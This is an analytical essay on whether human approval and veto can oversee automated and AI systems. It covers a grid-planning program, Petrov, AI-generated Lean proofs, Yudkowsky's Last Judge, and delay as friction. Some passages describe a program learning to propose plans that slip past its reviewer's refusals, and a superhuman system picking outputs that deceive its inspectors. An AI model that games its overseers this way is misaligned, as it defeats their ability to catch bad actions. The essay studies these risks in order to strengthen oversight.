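A program could weaken the veto without arguing, by learning which plans the manager refuses and sending her different ones. This is sometimes welcome, since a program that stops proposing to cut off the dialysis clinic has learned something about what she values. But she can only refuse plans that look bad to her, so a program that avoids her refusals will favour plans that look good to her, whether or not they are.

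Suppose a reviewer notices the flaw in half of all bad plans, and the program has three versions of each bad plan to choose from. If it can predict her reaction to each version and proposes one she would accept if there is one, she will refuse only when she would have noticed the flaw in all three. Assuming those chances are independent, the share of bad plans she catches falls from 50% to 12.5%.

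If the program has the same choice among good plans, her rate of false refusals falls even faster, from 2% to 0.0008%. If one plan in 1,000 is bad, as in the original grid example, her veto is now worth about 0.012 per decision, down from 0.030, and she refuses about one plan in 7,500 instead of one in 50. The grid company would probably conclude that the program had become excellent, even though its plans were as likely to be bad as before and she was catching fewer of the bad ones.

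Real programs won't predict a person this well, and three versions is an arbitrary number. But the effect can appear without anyone intending to deceive. A developer who trained the program to maximise approvals would push it in this direction.

### When a second guard makes the first one careless

The discussion so far has assumed that adding the manager never makes the program itself worse. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, questioned that kind of assumption after the attacks of September 2001, when the United States was sending more guards to its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, he argued that more guards could mean less security. His reasons included common-cause failure and "social shirking", in which each guard relaxes because somebody else is on duty. He also pointed to overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. The design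 researcher Don Norman endorsed the argument in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), observing that many attempts to make systems safer end up weakening them.

A little shirking can cancel the benefit of the manager's check. The program misses 1% of dangerous plans and she misses half of those, so 0.5% get past both. If the program's engineers test it less thoroughly because she will be checking its plans, and its miss rate rises to 2%, then 1% get past both, the same as with the well-tested program alone. If she also relaxes because the program is so good, and misses 75% instead of 50%, the figure rises to 1.5%. The region would then have been safer without her, if the engineers had tested the program thoroughly because no one else would check its plans.

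Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that such effects follow from plausible assumptions, but not how often they occur. In the earlier example, the prospect of the manager's veto could instead make the engineers more careful. Much probably depends on whether her refusals cause them trouble and on who is blamed when a bad plan goes through.

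People can also withhold their own judgment for better reasons than laziness, such as believing that a machine has better information. In 1988, David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS Sides, was near the Vincennes and watching the same aircraft. He saw it climbing steadily, detected none of the emissions he would expect from an F-14, and got no reaction when he aimed his missile radar at it. He independently and correctly concluded that it was an airliner. But Cox reports that Carlson didn't pass this on, because he assumed that the more advanced Aegis radar on the Vincennes had a better picture than his own.

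### What independence requires

A person's errors are reasonably independent of a machine's only if she has information from somewhere other than the machine, has no incentives pushing her towards the machine's answer, and has a reason to refuse it that didn't come from the machine.

Petrov met these conditions only in part. Ground radar gave him separate information, though slowly, and his main reason for doubt came from his own understanding of nuclear war. His incentives were less favourable, since he had orders to pass the warning on. Still, he was better placed than the Patriot crew, who believed that a missile was heading straight for them and so had a strong reason to fire.

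A more capable warning system would probably have removed most of Petrov's advantage over the machine. Its designers would have connected it to the ground radar and programmed it to treat an attack by five missiles as suspicious, so it would have flagged the 1983 alarm as suspect by itself. The remaining false alarms would include some that looked like a barrage, and for these the number of missiles, Petrov's main reason for doubt in 1983, would have become a reason to believe the machine. *Machine Failing* describes such an alarm in 1979, when training data got into American warning computers and they reported a major Soviet attack.

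The same applies to recommendations. As a system learns what its reviewer knows, it stops making the mistakes she would have caught, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones she can't see either. Suppose the grid program improves until it misses only 0.1% of dangerous plans, and the manager misses 95% of those. Her veto now stops 0.005% of dangerous plans, a hundredth of what it stopped at the start, even though she is no less competent.

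But a more capable system may still lack information like the repair crew's phone call. The grid company would be sensible to route such calls into the program too, which would improve its plans and remove one of the manager's few good reasons to refuse them. Alternatively, the company could reserve some source of information, such as a separate set of line sensors, for the manager alone. The plans would be somewhat worse, but her check on them wouldn't share the program's faults.

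## Can the outcome be checked when the reasoning cannot?

A person can sometimes check a machine's answer without knowing how the machine found it. Suppose a program reports that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Someone looking for those factors by trying the prime numbers in order has to do 23 divisions to reach 83, but confirming them takes one multiplication.

The program might have factored 8,051 using the fact that it equals 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or it might have guessed. Anyone who multiplies 83 by 97 will be equally sure of the answer either way. Checking the factors takes less effort than finding them, and the difference grows with the numbers. Nobody knows a practical way to factor a well-chosen 600-digit number on an ordinary computer, but a laptop can multiply two 300-digit numbers almost instantly.

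Now suppose the program reports that 8,053 has no factors except 1 and itself. There is no pair of numbers to multiply this time, so the obvious check is to repeat the whole search by dividing 8,053 by all 24 primes up to 89. Mathematicians know shorter ways to certify a prime, but none as simple as one multiplication. A single example can show that something exists, but showing that nothing of the kind exists usually takes a search or a general argument.

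The grid program's recommendation involves both kinds of claim. A colleague with a separate power-flow calculator could test whether cutting off the district would bring the line below its limit. But the recommendation also implies that no cheaper plan would work, and the manager could confirm that only by repeating the program's search through a huge number of plans. She might therefore be able to check that the plan works but not that it is the cheapest. That could be enough for a useful veto, because a plan that works but costs a little too much is rarely a disaster.

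### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians have recently had to deal with many answers whose reasoning they can't follow. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased AI model produced the results. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says that many of the proofs also come in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a mathematical argument.

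A proof in Lean consists of very small steps. Each has to follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or results that the computer has already checked. A small program, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if any of them fails. It applies the same rules whether a professor or a machine wrote the proof, and the check doesn't depend on understanding the idea behind the proof.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released 17 million lines of Lean and no ordinary paper. Reading the Lean at one line a second, without a break, would take more than six months. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that by the next day, independent mathematicians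 had confirmed all the steps with several proof-checkers. An invalid step could have survived only if all of those programs had unnoticed bugs.

Several checkers can still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes and so no exceptions. A company could likewise prove that its grid plans never overload a line as long as demand stays within the forecast, but a line could still fail when demand exceeded the forecast. The kernel can't check whether the formal statement expresses what people meant, so someone has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on. This is usually a far smaller job than reading the proof.

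Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe another mismatch, between a formal proof and the written proof that accompanies it. In one test they asked ChatGPT to write a flawed proof of a true theorem in Lean. The theorem was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. A user who thought the Lean check had confirmed her own argument would have gone on believing the false factorisation.

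They found similar mismatches in the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in September. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function. The closest results in the Lean code require five, which makes them weaker, and they rest on a different infinite series. In another case, the paper and the code differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

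Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, because the general problem is harder than any a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often a careful specialist would mistranslate a theorem.

How much such a mismatch matters depends on what the person is approving. If she only has to accept or reject the theorem, she needs a valid proof of the right statement, even if the written paper gives a different one. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But a mathematician who wants to borrow an estimate from the paper can't rely on the Lean check. Bastounis and colleagues want the paper to go through ordinary peer review.

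### What people have confirmed since

Most of the October release doesn't have this protection yet. About 42% of the main results have a formal version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

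Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is worried about the proofs that Lean hasn't verified, which are more than half.

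OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was still unchecked in late November, according to a Financial Times report relayed in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the newspaper that the result simplified his own work but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the Navier–Stokes problem, called the problem only "apparently" solved even though the result has a Lean proof, and that the institute's rules require a long review.

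A dispute about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is more about what the result means than whether the logic is valid. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense. It gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who at first kept it private because they wanted to be convinced it was correct. They released it in November after complaints about the secrecy, before they had finished assessing some parts. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, observes that their assessments of the main result mostly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. He disputes others' suggestion that those claims solve half of the prize problem. OpenAI also described part of the work as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted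 theory of particles and forces, but Woit objects that the physical model in the work has no Higgs field. If he is right, the result is not what OpenAI announced, even if Lean accepts every line and the code matches the written claims.

People can also find results in a proof that nobody asked for. In December, outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that one of OpenAI's proofs settles a harder problem about the complexity of circuits than the one the company had set its model. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* relayed New Scientist's report of the discovery. A proof-checker doesn't measure importance, so a person deciding which results to keep could have discarded this one.

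### When checking the outcome helps a veto

A person with a veto gains from checking the outcome under three conditions:

1. She can see the outcome before she commits to it.
2. The test covers what matters.
3. Nobody has optimised the proposal to pass the test.

The danger of optimising to pass a test depends on how many gaps the test has. A model could try a million arguments until the proof checker Lean accepted one, and that argument would still be valid (unless the model had found a bug in Lean). With an imperfect test, each further attempt raises the chance that something passes by exploiting a gap or by luck. Suppose a company has 20 useless drugs and each has a 5% chance of passing a trial by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A regulator who sees only the successful trial will probably think that the drug works.

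Sutherland complains that OpenAI hasn't published the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI put about 4,000 problems to the model and published work on 372 of them. The number of failures doesn't affect the validity of results with a formal proof. For the others, it matters how OpenAI chose them. If it kept whichever arguments looked convincing, its selection would favour errors that are hard to see, which is one reason to care about Sutherland's complaint.

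Here is how four kinds of proposal compare:

| Proposal | Can she see the outcome first? | Does the test cover what matters? | Can a proposal pass and still be bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes, if the formal statement expresses what people meant | Hardly, once someone has confirmed the statement |
| Drug candidate with a trial | Partly, in volunteers | It covers common effects but can miss rare or late ones | Yes, especially if the company reports only its best trial |
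| Grid disconnection | Partly, through a simulation | It covers the load on the line, but not the clinic unless someone includes it | Yes, especially if developers trained the program to win approval |
| Military strike | No | She may be able to check the target, but not the enemy's response | Yes, especially if the system has learned what commanders approve |

A person can learn whether a drug works without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. If an AI system proposes a molecule for reasons no chemist can follow, a trial can still show whether patients recover. But a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of missing a side effect that kills one patient in 10,000. If ten million people then take the drug, about 1,000 of them will die from it. This is partly why regulators keep collecting reports of side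 effects after they approve a drug, and they can withdraw it.

An officer considering a recommended strike is in a much worse position. She may be able to confirm from another source that the building is where the system puts it and that the enemy uses it. She can't know who will be inside when the missile arrives, or how the other side will retaliate. An assessment after the strike adds to the system's record and may help with later decisions, but it comes too late for this one.

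### Reversible trials

A reversible trial can let people partly check a plan that they otherwise couldn't check. The grid company could have its program split each disconnection into two recommendations: cut the district off for five minutes, then continue for the rest of the two hours. The manager could veto either one. Suppose the program predicts that the first step will reduce the load on the threatened line by 8%, but the meters show a reduction of 1%. She then has a good reason to refuse the second step, even though she still can't follow the optimisation. If the repair crew had taken the line out of service, a working meter would show no current.

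In the earlier example, one plan in 1,000 is bad, a bad plan does 100 units of harm and a good one produces 1 unit of benefit. Suppose that a bad plan does only 1 of its 100 units of harm in the first five minutes. The trial exposes 80% of bad plans and leads the manager to stop 1% of good ones by mistake. Compared with approving everything, her veto is worth

0.001 × 0.8 × 99 − 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.069

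per decision. The manager who caught half of the bad plans on judgement alone, and refused 2% of the good ones, gained 0.030.

The trial has to be long enough for the harm to appear. If a dialysis clinic's batteries last five minutes but not two hours, a short trial could go well and the full plan could still endanger patients. Many harmful actions, such as launching a missile, also have no reversible first step to try.

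### Is checking usually easier?

In 2022, several AI safety researchers disagreed about how far people could rely on checking to control machines more capable than themselves. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, made the hopeful case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.) He argued that in many fields, evaluating something is easier than producing it. Most computer scientists believe that for some problems, a computer can check a solution quickly but can't find one quickly. Comparing two products is also easier than designing a better one, and reviewing a paper is easier than writing it. Leike wanted AI systems to do alignment research and people to judge the results with help from other AI systems.

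Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, agreed, mostly based on experience. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argued that checking work is much easier than producing it in practically every area of research and development.

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that checking a solution is not, as a general rule, easier than producing one. The problems that computer scientists usually cite belong to a class called NP, which includes only problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so they can't show that checking is easy elsewhere. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. A programmer can do this in one line, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

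Wentworth's counterexample is correct, but a person with a veto can get around it by requiring whoever supplies the program to attach a proof that it stops, and refusing any program that comes without one. This makes checking easy again, but it also means refusing some good programs whose authors couldn't find a proof. Whether that is acceptable depends on the required ratio of hits to false refusals.

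Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, made a narrower and more pessimistic claim in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. It concerned what he called pivotal acts, meaning actions powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He claimed that if a superhuman system's output were powerful enough to do this, checking it would not make it safe to use. Its effects would depend on parts of the world that people understand poorly, and the system could choose outputs that would deceive the people inspecting them.

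He compared this to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They wouldn't know the physics it relied on, so they couldn't see why cold air would come out. But they could have built one, switched it on and felt the cold air. That would have shown whether it cooled a room, but not that a refrigerant leak might poison them or that some refrigerants would damage the ozone layer. The analogy therefore supports Yudkowsky best where a machine has side effects that nobody knows to test for.

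Leike and Wentworth disagree less than their titles suggest. Both can accept that some tasks are easy to check and others aren't. They differ on whether the tasks that matter most are easy to check, and it would be risky to assume that they are. Green's work on government algorithms suggests that prediction, one important class of task, is hard to check, since he holds that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

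Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about what people will have to check. Christiano expects AI systems to contribute to research in the ordinary way, with many results that people can test, use and correct, and he dislikes the idea of a pivotal act. Yudkowsky is concerned with a single output that people must accept or refuse before they can see its consequences, and that may come from a system trying to deceive them. Experience in research and development is good evidence about honest colleagues of roughly human ability, but much weaker evidence about a system that is more capable than its reviewers and is trying to deceive them. But Yudkowsky also claims that no decisive output can be checked, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that.

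The 2026 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is impressive evidence for Leike and Christiano's view, because people confirmed within a day an answer that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, since a theorem about prime numbers won't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, and a person can be certain that a proof is valid and still fear the system that found it. Understanding AI reports that he reacted to the news with alarm and compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium.

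The manuscripts without formal proofs are harder to reconcile with Leike's argument, because peer review was one of his examples. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, and specialists were still working through the manuscripts weeks later. Melissa Lee, a professor at Monash University, wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of these texts, he would probably have deleted them. Reviewing a paper may still be easier for a mathematician than writing it, but the machine writes so quickly that the mathematician's review is now the slow and laborious part. This is a serious problem for anyone with a veto over a fast machine, because new proposals may arrive faster than she can check them.

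### The Last Judge

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He considered whether the programmers should look at the predicted outcome before irrevocably starting such a system. They might appoint a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded, to look at the predicted future and approve or veto all of it with one bit, 1 or 0.

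The judge would check the outcome, not the reasoning, so in principle she wouldn't need to understand the AI. She would also judge the outcome before anyone committed to it, though she would see only a forecast. If the AI supplied that forecast, a fault in the AI could corrupt both the outcome it planned and the forecast she relied on to judge it.

Yudkowsky worried that the judge would refuse a good future. He thought something about the far future was certain to horrify people today, however well things went, because morals would have changed. He asked what Americans in 1800 would have thought of America in 2000. Some would have been glad that slavery had ended, but even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He used this example to ask whether people in the past should be able to veto the future.

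If good futures horrify the judge as often as bad ones do, she can't use her horror to tell them apart. A tolerant judge would refuse fewer good futures, but she might also accept more bad ones. In an example from Yudkowsky, a future society decides that infants should develop according to their own wishes, and they grow into strange minds instead of human adults. The judge sees the grieving parents, reads the society's sophisticated moral defence of its policy, and has to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky admitted that he wouldn't get ten such questions right.

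He also wrote that the programmers could halt the project but had no right to steer it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If they could refuse one design and try another, though, they would gain some influence over the result. He suggested allowing perhaps three tries, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). A person who can keep refusing until she likes what she sees is in effect choosing among the options, and with enough tries she can use her veto to steer the result.

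This proposal conflicts less with his pessimism of 2022 than it seems to. He wanted the programmers to trust no part of the system until they had seen it work better than they did, and he wasn't sure they would also need a judge. The judge would be a last safeguard on an AI they already had strong reasons to trust. His later claim was about people who hope to make an untrusted AI safe by checking its output.

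He also assumed that a refusal would leave humanity no worse off than before. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, questions this. Suppose a careful team's judge keeps refusing, and a rival is about to launch something much worse. The team might reasonably conclude that the judge was malfunctioning and launch without her approval. If Yudkowsky was right that every future contains something horrifying, the team should expect repeated refusals even from a working judge, and could learn little from them about whether she was malfunctioning.

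The post is mainly about a version in which the judge is an idealised mind that a computer derives from a real person. Suppose the designers start with a man called Steve but have a mistaken idea of what a human mind is. The mind they produce isn't really a version of Steve. It knows this, and feels so uncomfortable about blocking a human project that it approves a plan it would otherwise have stopped. Steve doesn't object, because he shares the designers' mistake. If the AI's goals depend on the same mistaken idea, a single error makes both the plan and the check on it fail.

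The post objects to relying on a Last Judge, but not to having one, since she might catch other failures. It compares her to a seatbelt, which protects a sensible driver but would be extremely dangerous for someone who believed it made every crash harmless. A team would make the same mistake if it trusted the judge to catch any error and so launched an AI it would otherwise have held back.

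## Does the delay itself protect anyone?

Even if the grid manager approves every plan she receives, the program has to wait while she reads the screen and presses a button. A required human step can therefore slow a machine down whatever the person decides, and some people defend the step for that reason.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this a "friction" role. They are law professors, and friction is one of nine roles that they think a person in the loop might be there to play:

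| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, or adjust for unusual circumstances |
| Resilience | Take over when the system breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the people it affects |
| Accountability | Answer for the result |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk |
| Friction | Slow the system, or slow its adoption |
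| Warm body | Keep a job |
| Interface | Help other people use the system |

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role they intend the human to play, because the roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies a decision needs insight into it but not the power to change it. A person whose job is to cause friction presumably needs neither, as long as the system has to wait for her. She could then do the job well even if she couldn't understand the system's reasoning.

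### Time, a ceiling and a cost

Friction might protect people by leaving time for new information to arrive, by limiting how many actions the system can take, or by making each request take enough time or effort to discourage frivolous ones.

The value of extra time depends on how quickly news of a problem arrives. Suppose that when a grid plan is bad, the phone call that exposes it is equally likely to come at any moment and takes an hour on average. The chance that it comes within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*), or about 15% for a ten-minute wait. In the earlier grid example, one plan in 1,000 is bad and does 100 units of harm, while a good plan brings 1 unit of benefit. The wait then prevents about 0.015 units of harm per decision, provided somebody acts on the call, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces a good plan's benefit by less than about 1.5%.

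A reviewer who spends two minutes on each case can approve at most 240 actions in eight hours, whether the system proposes 300 or 10,000. Suppose it proposes 10,000, of which 1% are bad, and she approves everything she sees. The number of bad actions taken falls from 100 to about 2, but the number of good ones falls from 9,900 to about 238. This limit blocks good and bad actions in the same proportion, so if the average action is worth taking, the limit does more harm than good.

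A ceiling is much more useful against a fault that makes many actions bad at once. Suppose a faulty update at nine o'clock makes every action harmful until an engineer notices at ten. The system would carry out 1,250 harmful actions in that hour without a reviewer, but only 30 with one, even if she approved every action she reviewed.

This protection lasts only while she takes two minutes per case. If she gets used to approving cases in five seconds, the ceiling rises to 5,760. So the inattention that makes her veto a formality also removes most of the delay. Her employer could raise the ceiling too, by hiring more reviewers or bundling a hundred actions into one request.

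The time a review takes discourages some requests. An engineer who knows that each request takes ten minutes of the manager's time may not bother her with a trivial one. But this screens requests by how much they matter to the person asking, who may care a great deal about a reckless plan. It also doesn't discourage a program that sends requests automatically, unless somebody charges its owner for the reviewer's time.

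### Delays without a reviewer

If delay itself protects people, it should do so even when nobody evaluates anything. Engineers have built many delays of this kind. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) describes an iPhone that locks its user out after a mistyped passcode, for longer with each mistake. It also describes proposals to fight spam by making a computer do otherwise pointless work before it sends each email. If the work takes one second, a computer can send at most 86,400 messages a day, which would hamper a spammer, though someone who writes ten wouldn't notice the delay.

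American gun laws provide some of the most direct evidence on the effects of delay. Many states have made buyers wait, typically two to seven days, between buying a handgun and receiving it. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) used every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014 to compare changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with changes in other states. Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or roughly 36 a year in an average state. Gun suicides fell by 7–11%, but this result did not hold up when the analysis allowed each state its own long-term trend.

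Waiting periods often come with background checks, which do involve an evaluation, so Luca and colleagues controlled for the checks. They also studied a natural experiment. From February 1994 to November 1998, the federal Brady Act imposed five-day waits on 19 states that would not otherwise have had them. Gun homicides again fell by 17%. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so people who had to wait for a gun apparently did not use other weapons instead.

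Later research is less encouraging about homicide. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) estimates that waiting periods reduce firearm homicides by 1% from the fifth year after a law takes effect, with a 95% range from a 13% fall to a 14% rise. That range excludes the earlier study's estimate of a 17% fall. The two studies may be measuring partly different things, since the Brady Act's waiting periods were in force for less than five years.

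The same study estimates that suicides fall by 2%, and its range again includes no effect. But Powell (2026), in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, found that handgun suicides rose by about 30% after Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour wait in 2015. That large effect comes from one state and was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). Wisconsin's rate had also been rising before the repeal, though Powell designed his method partly to deal with such problems. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* summarises the research as suggesting that waits may reduce firearm suicides, with limited evidence for homicides. Luca and colleagues were more confident about homicides. Waiting periods probably do save some lives, but it isn't clear how many, or whether they mainly prevent murders or suicides.

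It's also unclear how much of this evidence applies to machines. Luca and colleagues suggest that a buyer's anger or despair may pass before the gun arrives, that the opportunity to use it may pass, or that someone with a short-lived bad motive may decide not to buy one. Each explanation depends on a change in the person's mood or situation, but the grid program would recommend the same plan two days later if it had the same data. The evidence applies better to the people who use such systems. For example, a commander who asks for a list of targets an hour after losing soldiers might want a different list in the morning.

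Stock exchanges also use delays. Ohm and Frankle describe IEX, an exchange that sends every order through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. This delays each order by 350 microseconds, far too short a time for anyone to reconsider a trade. The delay is meant to reduce the advantage of high-frequency traders, whose computers profit from being slightly faster than everyone else's. IEX says this makes trading fairer, but the high-frequency traders call IEX unfair.

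A trading halt gives people time to think, but it can backfire. In January 2016, Chinese regulators introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes when the main share index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell by 7%. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days. The second time, the index reached the 7% limit within minutes of trading resuming, and the regulators then suspended the rule. Prices might have fallen anyway, but investors who expect a market to close have a reason to sell before it does. Economists call this a magnet effect. A human approval step could have a similar effect, because a commander who expects to wait an hour for permission might ask for it before he knows whether he needs to strike.

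### Making people pause

Delay might also improve the decision by giving the reviewer time to think. Designers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that interrupts a quick, habitual response. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

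*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an early experiment with AI advice, in which 199 online participants saw photographs of meals. They had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others waited 30 seconds, had to give their own answer first, or saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

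When the AI was wrong, participants who faced these obstacles picked the right ingredient to remove 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The three obstacles did not differ significantly, so a plain 30-second wait may have worked about as well as making people commit to an answer. But participants who had no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the obstacles recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

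It did not improve results overall, because people also rejected more good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) makes this criticism, and a rough estimate is possible from the averages that Buçinca and colleagues report:

| | Wrong suggestions rejected | Right suggestions rejected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 36% | 28% |
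| Wait, answer first or click to see | 52% | 33% |

The obstacles therefore raised the hit rate by 16 points and the false-refusal rate by about 5, a ratio of roughly 3 to 1. At that ratio, the benefit and harm roughly cancel out if one suggestion in four is wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. In the grid example, the ratio would have to be about 10 to 1 for them to cancel out. If a forced pause affected the grid manager in the same way as the obstacles, it would do more harm than good.

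Later findings are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) says that in single decisions, forcing functions reduce automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself) more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that people who do enjoy such thinking benefited more. *Who Does What* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions may have made automation bias worse.

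People also tend to dislike the designs that help them catch errors. In the meal experiment, participants rated the versions with obstacles as more complex, and those who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its approval screen based on staff preference might well choose the one with which staff caught the fewest errors.

### Would a timer do as well?

A machine can impose most of this friction without a person. A quota of 240 actions a day limits the damage from a faulty update just as well as a reviewer does, and it stays fixed late in the day, when a reviewer may start approving faster. A fee can discourage trivial requests. A timer can delay every action by ten minutes, and larger actions by longer. A company that wants only friction would do better to use these controls than to pay someone to approve requests.

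A timer can't use news that arrives while it runs. Somebody has to take the repair crew's call, see why it matters and stop the plan. The grid company could feed such calls into the program, but it can't anticipate every kind of relevant news. If a caller says that a hospital has just moved 30 patients to a building in the district, the manager will see the problem at once, even if nobody designed the program to check for that.

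This doesn't quite establish that the program should wait for her approval. The company could instead set a ten-minute timer and let her cancel the plan before time ran out, which would put her on the loop. She could act on the phone call equally well either way. The two arrangements differ only if she has left the room and nobody hears the news, because then the timer would let the plan go ahead.

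A machine could provide the benefits that come "whatever the person decides" more cheaply, which weakens the defence of human approval as friction. The benefit that requires a person comes from her changing her decision when she learns something. That depends on her judgement, but not on her ability to follow the program's reasoning. A manager who approves everything, even a plan that the repair crew has just told her is pointless, adds only a delay that a timer could provide.

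### When waiting is dangerous

Delay is harmful when the danger comes from not acting. If the line will overload in four minutes, a ten-minute review has the same effect as refusing to act. A Patriot crew with about a minute to stop a real missile would have the same problem. A required human step therefore protects people only if doing nothing is reasonably safe for as long as the step takes.

Nuclear decisions may allow very little time. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and officers need some of that time to detect it, assess the warning and reach the president. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoir *An American Life* (1990) that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. That is enough time to hear a summary and choose from a list of responses, but probably not to receive much new information.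 A few minutes may still be enough for a second sensor to check the first, as ground radar could in Petrov's case.

AI could give leaders more of this time or take it away. If software analysed warning data in one minute instead of five, the president could have four more minutes to decide. But commanders could instead use the time saved to act sooner. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warns that faster processing allows a faster pace of operations, which may endanger human oversight of the decisions and the plans behind them. He calls the principle of a human in the loop necessary but clearly insufficient.

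Kimball also wants nuclear states to abandon postures that call for prompt retaliation. That could improve the president's decision far more than a better briefing would. A government that plans to launch before enemy warheads arrive has to decide within their flight time. If it can rely on submarines that would survive an attack, it can wait to see whether any warheads land, and so learn whether the alarm was false. The protection depends on weapons and plans that make waiting tolerable, which a promise to keep a human in the loop doesn't provide.

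Delay also gives people a reason to remove the human step. Schulman expected pressure to drop approval rules because they slow things down, and Anthropic already has a classifier handle most of its coding agent's approval prompts. Competition adds to this pressure. Crootof and colleagues mention that regulators could require human approval of individual trades to reduce the risks of high-frequency trading. If each approval took two minutes, a firm that adopted this rule alone would soon lose the business to its rivals. If a regulator imposed the rule on every firm, none would gain an advantage by trading faster, although traders might move to another country.

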